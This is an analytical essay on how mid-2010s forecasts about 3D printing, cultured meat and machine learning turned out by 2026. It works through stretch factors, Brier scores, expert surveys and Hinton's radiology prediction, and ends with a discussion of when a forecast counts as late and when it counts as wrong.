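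Printing is also slow. A Chinese shoe factory described in 央视财经's *出口暴涨116.6%！国产“新顶流” 全球爆单* (2026) needs up to four hours to print a pair and makes 3,000 pairs a month. At four hours a pair, a printer running day and night makes about 180 pairs a month, so a million pairs a month would take more than 5,500 printers. An injection moulding machine can form a simple part in under a minute. Printing is faster for small orders, because making a mould takes weeks. The same report describes a Shenzhen company that prints 100 sets of soft skin for robots in 15 to 20 days, compared with 60 days by conventional methods.

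### Which error dominates

Forecasts of printer shipments and industry revenue were wrong mainly about timing. Most of the levels forecast in the table were reached, but took 1.5 to 2.75 times as long as predicted.

The McKinsey Global Institute's estimate was wrong mainly about size. Industry revenue in 2025 was about a tenth of the $230 billion low end of its range, so every dollar of revenue would have to bring more than nine dollars of benefit to reach that figure. The consumer part of the estimate looks worst. The whole consumer market, including printers, was $6.0 billion in 2025, according to a Creality press release carried by AAP, and Creality's prospectus puts worldwide sales of finished printed products at under $1 billion in 2024.

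People also print things for themselves, which sales figures don't include, but they have to buy the plastic. 财联社 puts spending on consumer printing materials at $1.3 billion in 2025. At about $15 a kilogram, that would buy roughly 87,000 tonnes, or 0.02% of the more than 400 million tonnes of plastic the world produces each year.

The claim that 3D printing would replace much of mass manufacturing is the forecast most likely to have been wrong about direction. It seldom came with a date, and printing's share of manufacturing has grown, but mostly alongside moulding. A printer company told 财联社 that the three most common industrial uses are tools that hold work in place on production lines, prototypes that engineers check before paying for a mould, and complex parts in small numbers. The first two help conventional factories. UnionTech, a leading maker of industrial printers, told CONTEXT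 that demand for its metal printers was strong among makers of shoe moulds.

The industry's sources of revenue have also changed. Shipments of industrial printers, which cost more than $100,000, fell in 2025 for the fourth year in a row. Revenue from printing services grew 15.5% to $11.7 billion, according to 3D Printing Industry's *AM sector revenue reaches $24.2bn as growth shifts from machines to services*. Many customers now order printed parts from specialists, which is nearly the opposite of the predicted factory in each home.

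World manufacturing adds about $17 trillion of value a year, and the 3D printing industry's revenue equals roughly 0.14% of that. If 3D printing keeps growing at 11% a year and manufacturing at 3%, 3D printing will take nearly 60 years to reach 10%.

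## How did the cultured meat forecasts of the mid-2010s turn out?

Nobody had yet sold any cultured meat in the mid-2010s, whereas people could already buy 3D printers when forecasters predicted how fast that market would grow. Cultured meat, also called cultivated or lab-grown meat, is animal tissue that producers grow from a small sample of cells instead of raising and slaughtering an animal. They feed the cells a nutrient liquid in a tank called a bioreactor, then harvest and shape them into food.

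Mark Post of Maastricht University unveiled the first cultured burger in 2013. It took two years and €250,000 to make, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026). A few days later Post put the cost at $70 a kilogram, which Animal Charity Evaluators interprets as an estimate for mass production. In 2016 the start-up Memphis Meats, now called Upside Foods, made a meatball for a reported $40,000 a kilogram. Even so, companies and scientists kept saying that products were a few years away.

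### 273 predictions

The fullest record of what they said is a dataset from 2021. Dullaghan, in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, gathered 273 public predictions for Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charitable funders. Of these, 84 had resolved, nine of them correctly and 75 incorrectly. Sixty-five of the resolved predictions said when products would be on sale, and 56 of those failed, every one because the forecaster expected sales too soon. (The failures by category add up to 79, because Dullaghan later raised the number of failed sales predictions from 52 to 56 without changing the total.)

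In a January 2022 update to the online forum copy of *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, Dullaghan reported that 90 sales predictions had resolved, 10 correctly and 80 incorrectly. Again, all the incorrect predictions were too early.

That is a success rate of 11%, compared with the 35% Mullins found for older forecasts, but Mullins was more lenient about dates. In August 2009 Jason Matheny of New Harvest, a charity that funds research on cultured meat, thought companies could bring cultured burgers and nuggets to market within ten years. The first sale came 11 years and four months later. Dullaghan counts this forecast as a failure, but it would pass Mullins's 30% rule.

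### The nine successes

The sales predictions that came true did so because of one product. On 19 December 2020, a private club in Singapore began serving chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured meat, made by the American company Eat Just. Two nugget dishes together cost about $17, and Eat Just lost money on them. The club later offered about ten portions a week, for takeaway only. A volunteer tried twice to order some for Rethink Priorities but got none.

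Three of the nine successful forecasters gave only a minimum wait. Scientists said in 2010 that it would take "at least another five to 10 years", Post said in 2017 that he was at least three years from selling a product, and the Israeli company Aleph Farms said in December 2018 that its product was at least two years away. Like most of Brooks's forecasts about cars, these forecasts stay correct even if the product never arrives. Aleph Farms is also among the failures, because in the same month it expected its steak to be ready to sell within two years.

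Three more successes are weak for other reasons. Eat Just was announcing its own nugget sale, due that same week. Kate Krueger of New Harvest said in January 2020 that nuggets and burgers "might be available" within two years, which no outcome could have contradicted. Post predicted in 2014 that there would be a "commercially viable" product within seven years, but a nugget sold at a loss hardly qualifies.

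The remaining three forecasts are real successes. Peter Verstrate, who founded Mosa Meat with Post, said in 2016 that expensive products should be available in five years. Bruce Friedrich of the Good Food Institute (GFI), a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, said in March 2018 that they would arrive in two to three years. Unnamed scientists said in December 2018 that cultured meat would be on sale within two years, and were right almost to the day. Nobody in the dataset correctly predicted sales more than seven years ahead.

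### Flaws in the sample

Most of the predictions came from companies, which need investors, staff and press coverage, so many were closer to promises than to forecasts. Dullaghan did not search systematically and warns that the sample is probably unrepresentative. Several companies appear more than once, so the failures are not independent. Too few forecasters gave probabilities to calculate a Brier score.

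An early count of missed forecasts includes too many from forecasters who chose early dates, because their predictions fall due first. If in 2018 one company expected to start selling in 2020 and another in 2030, only the first could have missed its date by 2021. The futurist Anders Sandberg suggested a related bias, in which people who think a technology impossible or irrelevant seldom publish a date for it.

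The effect of short horizons should have faded by now, because most of the 113 sales predictions still open in 2021 have since come due. Only 18 had horizons longer than five years. The great majority were recent and named a particular company or a meat other than chicken. According to GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026), only seven of the 142 companies dedicated to cultured meat and seafood had permission to sell a product anywhere. Almost any prediction that one of the others would be selling meat to the public by 2025 has therefore failed.

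The pandemic may have delayed some products due in 2020 or later, but it can't explain the earlier misses. Eat Just, then called Just, first promised a product by the end of 2018, and then a nugget in Asia in 2019.

### First sale, approval, price and volume

How late the forecasts were depends on the milestone. The stretch factors below count months, because many of the horizons were short.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Made | Due | Outcome | Stretch factor |
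|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis Meats | Products on the market | January 2016 | Early 2021 | 2023, in the United States | 1.5 |
| Post | A price the wider public will accept | February 2017 | 2023 to 2025 | Not by 2025 | At least 1.1 |
| Just | First product on sale | February 2018 | End of 2018 | December 2020 | 3.4 |
| Friedrich | Expensive products on sale | March 2018 | 2020 to 2021 | December 2020 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
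| Memphis Meats | On the menu at high-end restaurants | March 2018 | 2019 | 2023 | About 3 |
| Memphis Meats | Production cost of $3 to $4 a pound | March 2018 | 2021 | Not yet | At least 2.3 |

American regulators approved the sale of cultured chicken in June 2023. In early 2026 companies could also sell cultured meat in Singapore and Australia, but the European Union had not approved any. The British company Ivy Farm won UK approval in November 2026 to sell its cultured beef, but only as a pet food ingredient, according to BusinessGreen's *Lab-grown Wagyu gets tails wagging with regulatory approval for UK pet food* (2026).

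Some American states have instead banned cultured meat. A federal appeals court upheld Florida's ban (Protein Report, *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge*, 2026). Upside and the salmon producer Wildtype argued against Texas's two-year ban before another appeals court (Protein Report, *Ivy Farm wins UK approval for cell-cultured Wagyu pet food*, 2026). The bans hurt sales now, but Florida passed the first one in 2024, after most of the dates in the table.

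Funding for cultured meat companies also fell, from $139 million in 2024 to $73.9 million in 2025, and the number of companies GFI counts fell from 155 to 142 through mergers and closures. Believer Meats, an Israeli company that had built a large American factory, is defunct. Upside Foods has confirmed its interest in buying the factory (Harvey, 2026, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*).

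The most recent progress has been on price. In November 2026 Upside began selling chicken to Californian restaurants, offices and universities at prices it describes as comparable to those of premium organic chicken (Ataman, 2026, *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*). The product mixes cultured cells with soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil, so its price is not the price of pure cultured meat. Of the 28 price-parity predictions in Dullaghan's dataset, three had failed by 2021 and most of the rest gave dates from 2024 to 2031. Those for 2024 and 2025 have now failed too. Upside's launch could support those for 2026, if parity can be judged on a blended product and against an expensive kind of chicken.

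Upside says it can make more than a million pounds of cultivated chicken a year, or about 450 tonnes. FoodBev Media's *Upside Foods launches cultivated chicken as production scales* reports that this is a 10,000-fold rise in capacity, up from about 45 kilograms a year. The world produced 346 million tonnes of meat in 2018, according to Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050*, so Upside's yearly capacity equals about 41 seconds of world production at the 2018 rate.

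### Why it costs so much

The cells grow in a liquid called growth medium, which contains sugar, amino acids, vitamins, salts and growth factors, the proteins that prompt cells to divide. The head of Finless Foods, a start-up making cultured fish, told Fortune (2017) that the medium made up 99% of the cost of its first croquettes, which came to $19,000 a pound.

The medium's share of the cost depends on its price and on how densely the cells grow. If cells fill a fraction *d* of the tank, each kilogram of meat needs at least 1/*d* litres of medium, so

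$$\text{medium cost per kg} \ge \frac{\text{price per litre}}{d}$$

| Price of medium | Cells fill 5% of the tank | Cells fill 25% of the tank |
|---|---|---|
| $100 a litre | $2,000 per kg | $400 per kg |
| $5 a litre | $100 per kg | $20 per kg |
| $0.20 a litre | $4 per kg | $0.80 per kg |

These are minimums, because dense cells exhaust the medium and need more of it. In a 2020 GFI survey, just over half the suppliers who answered expected the average medium to cost more than $5 a litre at the end of 2021. In 2025, several companies announced a cost of $0.20 a litre or less. If those figures hold at scale, the medium is no longer the main obstacle.

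Feed-grade lysine, an amino acid, costs about €3 a kilogram, while the purer pharmaceutical grade costs €227. Companies say that their cells can live on cheaper grades of nutrients or on ground-up plants. The chemical engineer David Humbird considered this unrealistic in a 2020 cost study. He estimated that meat from ordinary animal cells would cost more than $200 a kilogram, and that the cost would fall only if the cells became more efficient.

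Cell density is limited because crowded cells run short of oxygen and their waste poisons them. Rethink Priorities, drawing mainly on Humbird, estimated that cells could fill at most about 25% of the tank's volume. Future Meat, which later became Believer Meats, claimed 36%, but only in a small facility.

If cells fill 25% of a 20,000-litre tank, each batch yields at most about five tonnes of cells. At ten days a batch, a tank makes about 180 tonnes a year. Producing 100,000 tonnes a year, or 0.03% of the world's meat, would therefore take about 560 tanks. At Rethink Priorities' figure of $778,000 a tank, they would cost about $430 million. Spread over ten years of full production, that is 43 cents a kilogram, so the cost of the tanks themselves isn't prohibitive.

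Keeping the tanks sterile is harder. Cells in a tank have no immune system to protect them, and bacteria divide many times faster than animal cells, so a contaminated batch can become worthless within days. Drug makers deal with this by working in clean rooms, which a food company can hardly afford. Mosa Meat argues that a sealed tank can stand in an ordinary food factory. The Australian company Vow has made cultured quail in a 20,000-litre tank, about the scale of the largest drug plants, but it sells the meat as foie gras and other luxuries, so its success is little evidence that cultured meat can be made cheaply.

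Friedrich, whose 2018 forecast was one of the successes, thinks cultured meat is late because it lacks money and approvals. His *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026) reports that Mosa Meat has cut its costs 100,000-fold since 2013, to about €8 a pound by his calculation. It also quotes an industry adviser who reviewed five companies' cost analyses and found that all five could match the price of ordinary meat if they built commercial-scale factories. These are company figures passed on by a long-time advocate, and investors so far have mostly declined to fund the factories.

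### The 2022 panel and its critics

Rethink Priorities asked five highly ranked forecasters from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and one cultured meat scientist to estimate future production. Each spent about 15 hours on this in late 2021, without seeing the others' answers. They forecast how much cultured meat companies would sell in any 12 months before each of several dates, counting only meat made mostly from cultured cells and assuming that no transformative AI arrived first.

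| Sold in a year | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 tonnes | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| More than 1 million tonnes | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| More than 10 million tonnes | – | 3% | 18% |
| More than 50 million tonnes | – | – | 9% |

In 2025 the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two evaluators examine this forecast. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, found the method sound but the result misleadingly pessimistic. Manheim mainly objected that the questions ignored luxury products, which could fund the expansion that makes a mass product cheap, as expensive electric cars did. Manheim also found that the reference material overstated the price of one growth factor 1,000-fold, and worried that the forecast had discouraged donors and so become partly self-fulfilling.

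Another objection is to how Rethink Priorities averaged the forecasts. It converted each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and took the geometric mean, which is a reasonable method but gives low answers more influence than an ordinary average does. If two forecasters say 45% and four say 3%, the ordinary average is 17%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 8%. The panel was split in much this way on the 50-million-tonne question, with two members above 40%, so the 9% in the table hides a sharp disagreement.

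The other evaluator, a biologist who works in the field, thought the forecast was out of date because it relied on cost data from around 2020. Since then, regulators had approved more products, companies had claimed costs below $20 a kilogram, and the number of researchers had passed a level that the panel had given only about a 50% chance of being reached by 2036.

Since the evaluations, Upside's launch has supported the evaluators, but Manheim had counted Believer Meats among the companies about to start operating larger plants. Dullaghan wrote in March 2022 that he would become more optimistic if a company publicly demonstrated production of more than 1,000 tonnes within two years. More than four years later, Upside's entire yearly capacity is less than half of that.

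Manheim agreed with the panel that sales would probably still be below 100,000 tonnes in 2031. To reach that level by then, production would have to nearly triple every year from Upside's 450 tonnes. Reaching it by 2051 would take growth of only 24% a year, so Manheim has a good case that the panel's 46% chance was too low. Reaching 50 million tonnes by 2051 would take growth of 59% a year for 25 years. Solar capacity grew by about 33% a year from 2010 to 2025, so the panel's 9% chance for that outcome does not look too pessimistic.

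### Late, wrong or undecided?

Most of the dates companies set for their first sales passed with nothing on sale, but cultured meat did reach restaurants, usually after one and a half to three times the forecast wait. Sandberg's description, "a rate mistake, but perhaps not an eventual outcome mistake", fits these forecasts of first sales.

The mass-supply forecasts whose dates have passed greatly overestimated how much cultured meat companies would produce. Early forecasts had companies mass-producing it by 2021, but five years later Upside says it can make only about 450 tonnes a year. Production has risen from zero, so the forecasts have not been wrong about direction so far, but such a small increase is weak evidence that cultured meat will ever replace much farmed meat. The forecasts would be wrong about direction only if it never does, and nobody can establish that yet. How long to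 keep believing an open forecast is a separate problem, but after twenty years of forecasts that cultured meat was "a few years away", the companies' next dates are worth little.

Sales volume will be better evidence than price, because investors can fund the sale of small quantities below cost, as happened in Singapore. If Upside sells its full million pounds a year at a profit and uses the proceeds to build more tanks, the forecasts of mass supply will look wrong about timing. If it can't, more companies will probably fail, as Believer Meats did, and it will seem more likely that the forecasts were wrong about direction.

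## How did the machine learning forecasts of the mid-2010s turn out?

The largest set of machine learning forecasts from the mid-2010s came from researchers who answered a confidential survey. They had little to gain by sounding hopeful, unlike the companies seeking investors that made most of the cultured meat forecasts. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The respondents gave dates for 32 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a school essay and winning a mathematics competition. They also gave dates for HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but those forecasts can't be scored yet. The surveyors pointed out that many of the dates fell within ten years, a period that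 ended in mid-2026, so events would show how reliable the experts were.

### What "feasible" meant

The question was when each task would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. This definition separates a technology's arrival from its spread, which Zimmer's forecasts for Lyft did not do. But it makes the forecasts harder to score, because although a public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, the lack of one may only mean that nobody has tried. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a later survey, asked instead when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which anyone can check.

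Each respondent considered four tasks chosen at random, so between 24 and 52 people judged each task. Half of the respondents named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the second group usually gave later dates. The surveyors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves for each task, and took the year when the average reached 50% as the forecast.

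By these median dates, 20 of the 32 tasks would be feasible within ten years. The order roughly follows how hard the tasks are for people. The respondents expected machines to play the video game Angry Birds in 3 years, fold laundry as well as a shop assistant in 5.6 years, write simple computer programs in 8.2 years, and do a mathematician's research in 43.4 years.

### The score in 2023

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded all 32 tasks for Rethink Priorities six and a half years after the survey. The survey's definition of "feasible" gives a laboratory up to a year to do a task, so he compared what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023 with the forecasts for 5.5 years. He used only the answers from people who had named years, which implied that about nine tasks would have become feasible. He judged that ten had, and thought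 the true number was between seven and 15.

The ten included transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, winning at poker and answering several kinds of factual question. Levermore gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Correcting for hype by making every wait 1.5 times longer, or for excessive caution by making every wait 1.5 times shorter, would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27. The summary and main text of Levermore's post differ on which score belongs to which change.

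A second copy of the post by Levermore gives 0.21 instead of 0.19, and his published table supports the higher figure. He rounded each forecast to one of the three probabilities that the respondents had been given, mostly downwards, which produces this calculation:

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Met by February 2023 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
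| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Most of the penalty comes from six tasks that machines managed sooner than the respondents thought likely. Levermore's rounding exaggerates the penalty for these tasks. For example, the respondents gave programming in Python a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, so their implied probability at 5.5 years was well above the 10% that Levermore used.

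The respondents would also have scored 0.21 by giving every task the same 31% chance, which is the share that came true. They therefore did well mainly because they judged the overall pace of the field correctly. They had some idea of which tasks would come first, since four of the eight tasks they gave at least a 50% chance had happened, compared with six of the other 24. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31. He thought text and coding had moved faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

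### Alexander's reading

The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander was at first more impressed. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), he estimated when AI first achieved each task and called the accuracy of the 2016 respondents "mind-boggling". He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late. But by the dates in his table, six tasks were ahead of their forecasts and eight were behind, three of them by a year or less. Only Angry Birds missed the date by which the respondents had been 90% sure AI would achieve it.

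His favourite example was the high-school history essay. The respondents had forecast it for 2023, and he thought AI first achieved it that year. But 2023 is the median answer to only one of the two forms of the question. The paper's combined forecast is 2026, 9.6 years after the survey, so the essay came about three years earlier than forecast.

The verdict on the essay forecast also depends a lot on the judge. Levermore had marked the forecast as unmet because the task required high grades, and a history teacher he knew gave ChatGPT's essay on whaling and the industrial revolution 5 out of 9, a good pass but not a high mark. He later wrote in the comments under *Scoring forecasts* that GPT-4, a stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, seemed to meet the standard.

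### Forecasting the past

Alexander changed his mind about the experts when he looked at their next set of answers. In 2022 Katja Grace, who had led the first survey, put the same questions to a mostly new group of about 740 researchers. They gave future dates for some tasks that AI had already done. They forecast the poker task for 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten professional players in 2019, and all three people who judged the milestones agreed that this met the task. They forecast that AI would write simple Python programs in 2025, but by Alexander's dates it had been doing so since 2021.

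Perhaps the respondents assumed that nobody would ask about a task already done, and so imagined a harder one. Alexander tests this with ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. The judges ruled that it achieved five tasks that AI had not yet achieved when people answered. The respondents had put these between four and ten years away, so their stretch factors are about 0.03 to 0.06. This is decent evidence against that explanation, though someone reading the tasks strictly might not have credited ChatGPT with all five.

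Alexander suspects that many respondents don't use a model of AI progress and instead name a wait that sounds reasonable: about three years for an easy task, five to ten for a middling one and around 50 for a hard one. People who always name the same wait would give a date six years later in 2022 than in 2016, while people who remembered their reasons and learned nothing new would give the same date. The date for the median task slipped by three years, halfway between the two. The habit did no harm in 2016, because the middling tasks really were five to ten years away, but by 2022 some were only months away.

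If Alexander is right, part of the good score in 2023 was luck. But the respondents also learned something between the surveys. By his figures, they moved their forecast for AI winning the Putnam mathematics competition from 2051 to 2027, and the new date turned out to be close.

The largest survey, in autumn 2023, drew answers from 2,778 researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that the average date for the 32 original tasks had moved one year earlier since 2022. As a year had also passed, the expected waits had shrunk by about two years. ChatGPT had arrived in between, and the respondents had evidently noticed. They still thought that AI would need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. (These are seven questions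 for which an American institute offered $1 million each in 2000.)

### Mathematics, decades early

The Putnam is a six-hour exam of 12 problems for North American undergraduates. In 2016 the median forecast was that AI would take 33.8 years, until 2050, to match the exam's best entrants. In December 2025 a program by the start-up Axiom solved all 12 problems. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the program solved eight by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

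Disallowing extra days, which human entrants don't get, would probably move the date by months rather than years. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, the best AI systems scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, and a model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks in July 2026, according to Chen (2026), *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

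The research task was harder to meet. It required AI to routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, and to come up with the theorems itself. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI as recently as mid-2024. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reported that AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research, giving as an example the unit distance problem, the question of how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

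By May 2026, five leading journals had accepted articles containing proofs by Axiom's program, although people wrote the articles (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). In June, the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in a test of research-level mathematics (Howlett, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, 2026). In August, OpenAI released ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade (OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*).

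The "routinely" part of the forecast became hard to dispute in October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the papers fully solve 63% of these problems and settle special cases of another 27%. About 42% come with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. The 372 came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its model, a success rate of about 9% on problems that mathematicians had already tried and failed to solve. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so the model was also working "autonomously". Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing.

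The most famous results came at the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced. It says that the points where this function equals zero, apart from a known set of exceptions, all lie on one line. In October OpenAI's model proved that part of the region around that line contains no zeros, which nobody had managed before. About six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, as is the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, to which OpenAI had released a solution in September.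 The 2023 respondents had expected to wait 27 years for a result of this kind and waited three, a stretch factor of 0.11.

AI has least clearly met the condition that it generate the theorems itself, because people chose most of the problems. October's result on the Riemann hypothesis may be a partial exception. The mathematician Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the hypothesis itself. Even if AI took until 2037 to meet every part of the 2016 task, it would have taken less than half the forecast time.

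### The record after ten years

The table covers 11 of the 32 tasks and gives the median dates from the 2016 paper. If AI had not achieved a task when a judge last graded it, the stretch factor is a minimum.

| Task | Forecast wait, in years | Due | Outcome | Source | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 3.0 | 2019 | Not by June 2023 | Alexander | At least 2.3 |
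| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2020 | 2019 | Alexander | 0.8 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 5.6 | 2022 | Not by June 2023 | Alexander | At least 1.3 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | 6.0 | 2022 | Not by June 2023 | Alexander | At least 1.2 |
| Transcribe speech in noisy places | 7.8 | 2024 | 2022 | Alexander | 0.8 |
| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 | 2024 | 2021 | Alexander | 0.6 |
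| Write a good high-school essay | 9.6 | 2026 | 2023 | Alexander | 0.7 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 9.8 | 2026 | 2022 | Alexander | 0.6 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 11.6 | 2028 | 2021 | Alexander | 0.4 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 33.8 | 2050 | December 2025 | Axiom | 0.3 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 43.4 | 2059 | 2026, if people may choose the theorems | Leech and colleagues | 0.2 |

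All eight tasks with a date of achievement were achieved earlier than forecast. Using the geometric mean of their stretch factors, they took about half the forecast time. That average overstates the speed of AI progress because it leaves out the three overdue tasks. The longest forecasts were also the furthest off, which fits the second half of Amara's law, but there are only two of them, both in mathematics.

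The grades for laundry and games date from 2023. If AI still can't do these tasks, their minimums would now be higher, but if it managed them soon after 2023, the minimums are close to the true values. Robots have improved at folding. In October 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed one emptying a dryer and folding the clothes, though more slowly than a person would. The median respondent in 2016 thought it 90% likely that a robot would match a shop assistant at folding by 2026.

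Some of the 32 tasks belong in neither group. For example, a 5-kilometre race between a two-legged robot and the fastest human runners was not forecast to happen until 2028. AI has probably achieved others since the 2023 grades, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur, which was forecast for 2024.

### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known machine learning forecast of 2016 came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

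AI caught up quickly on narrow tasks. In 2017 Stanford researchers reported that their program CheXNet, trained on about 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than the average of four radiologists. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, a later system sorted breast scans by risk so that one radiologist instead of the usual two could read most of them. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the screening found 29% more cancers than the usual method.

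But the number of radiologists has grown. In 2023, about 37,500 were treating patients in Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, and American hospitals have struggled to hire enough. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's forecast.

The verdict again depends on the milestone. If it is beating radiologists at finding one disease, that happened in about a year, a stretch factor of 0.2. If it is beating them across all the scans they read, five years was too short. If it is a shrinking need for new radiologists, which was the point of the advice, Hinton was wrong about the direction. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of the forecast about images,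 but not of the advice. A medical student who took it in 2016 would have missed out on a profession that was short of staff when the training would have ended.

Better software did not reduce the number of radiologists, partly because reading images is only some of their work. They also decide which scan a patient needs, carry out procedures, discuss results with other doctors and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Many of the programs detect only one or two conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. Hinton went from predicting what a machine could do to predicting how many radiologists hospitals would employ, which needs a separate forecast. The survey's respondents avoided this mistake because they were asked only what would be feasible.

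### Why text and mathematics outran robotics

The tasks that machines managed earlier than forecast were mostly in language, coding and mathematics, with some in image processing. Folding laundry and playing several video games were late. The respondents seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people, so proving a theorem looked much harder than folding a shirt. The roboticist Hans Moravec had warned in the 1980s that this ranking fails for machines, because it was easier to get computers to do well on adult intelligence tests than to give them the movement and perception of a one-year-old.

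One reason is that models can learn from the vast amounts of text and code on the internet, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel and do when they pick up a crumpled shirt. Robotics companies have to collect that data themselves, often by having people steer the robots.

Practice is also slower in the physical world. According to the survey, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself. A robot that folded one shirt a minute nonstop would need about 190 years to match that number. A thousand robots could do it in ten weeks, but somebody would have to buy and repair them and crumple the shirts again after each attempt.

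Checking matters as much as practice. A computer can run a program to see whether it works, or check a proof in Lean, without a person looking at it. This gives a model a reliable signal to learn from and makes its failures easy to discard. A robot that ruined nine shirts in ten would be useless in a shop. OpenAI's model failed to produce a result on about nine in ten of the problems it received in 2026, but it was still a major success because mathematicians needed only the results it did produce.

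Video games fit this explanation less well. A program can play them quickly and the score shows who won, yet several of the game tasks were late. The wording of the tasks explains some of the delay. The StarCraft task limited the program to a video of the screen, and another task limited practice on Atari games to 20 minutes. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft 2 players in 2019 but did not reach a 50% win rate against the very best. Laboratories also moved their money and staff to language models. The Angry Birds task may well have been feasible for years, in the survey's sense, without any leading laboratory thinking it worth attempting.

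## When is a forecast merely late, and when is it wrong?

Forecasters gave dates for putting a million robotaxis on the road and for mass-producing cultured meat. Those dates have passed, and neither has happened. When a deadline passes, a technology that will arrive in three years looks the same as one that will never arrive, so nobody can refute the excuse that the forecast was "right but early."

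### Knowing what but not when

Gwern makes the best case that forecasters are often right when they say they only got the timing wrong. Technologists frequently foresee what will become possible and popular, but they nearly always misjudge when, and someone else makes the money. The company General Magic was planning pocket-sized networked touchscreen devices in 1989, almost two decades before Apple and Google made fortunes from them.

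Virtual reality shows why it is hard to predict when a technology will arrive. Its pioneers could describe a good headset long before anyone could make one cheaply. One of them, Jaron Lanier, blames the delay on the cost of sensors, displays and batteries, which no virtual reality project could have lowered. Prices fell because phone makers were producing small screens by the billion. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says that someone could have built its headset for about $500 by 2008, but nobody was paying attention. So even after the parts became cheap, the date depended on someone happening to try.

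Uncertain timing is a problem for a founder, who has money for a few years and needs the right moment. Waiting for certainty doesn't help, because a rival who guesses earlier may take the market. Investors have a similar problem. Someone who knew in 1909 that everybody would drive would still not have known which of the 272 car companies to invest in. Three came out on top, and two of those later went bankrupt.

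Gwern thinks such forecasts are more useful to people who can try repeatedly. A venture capital firm could back a failed idea again after two and a half years, then after five more, then ten, then 20. If the idea is hopeless, the firm will have paid for only five attempts in nearly 40 years, without having to decide whether the idea was late or wrong.

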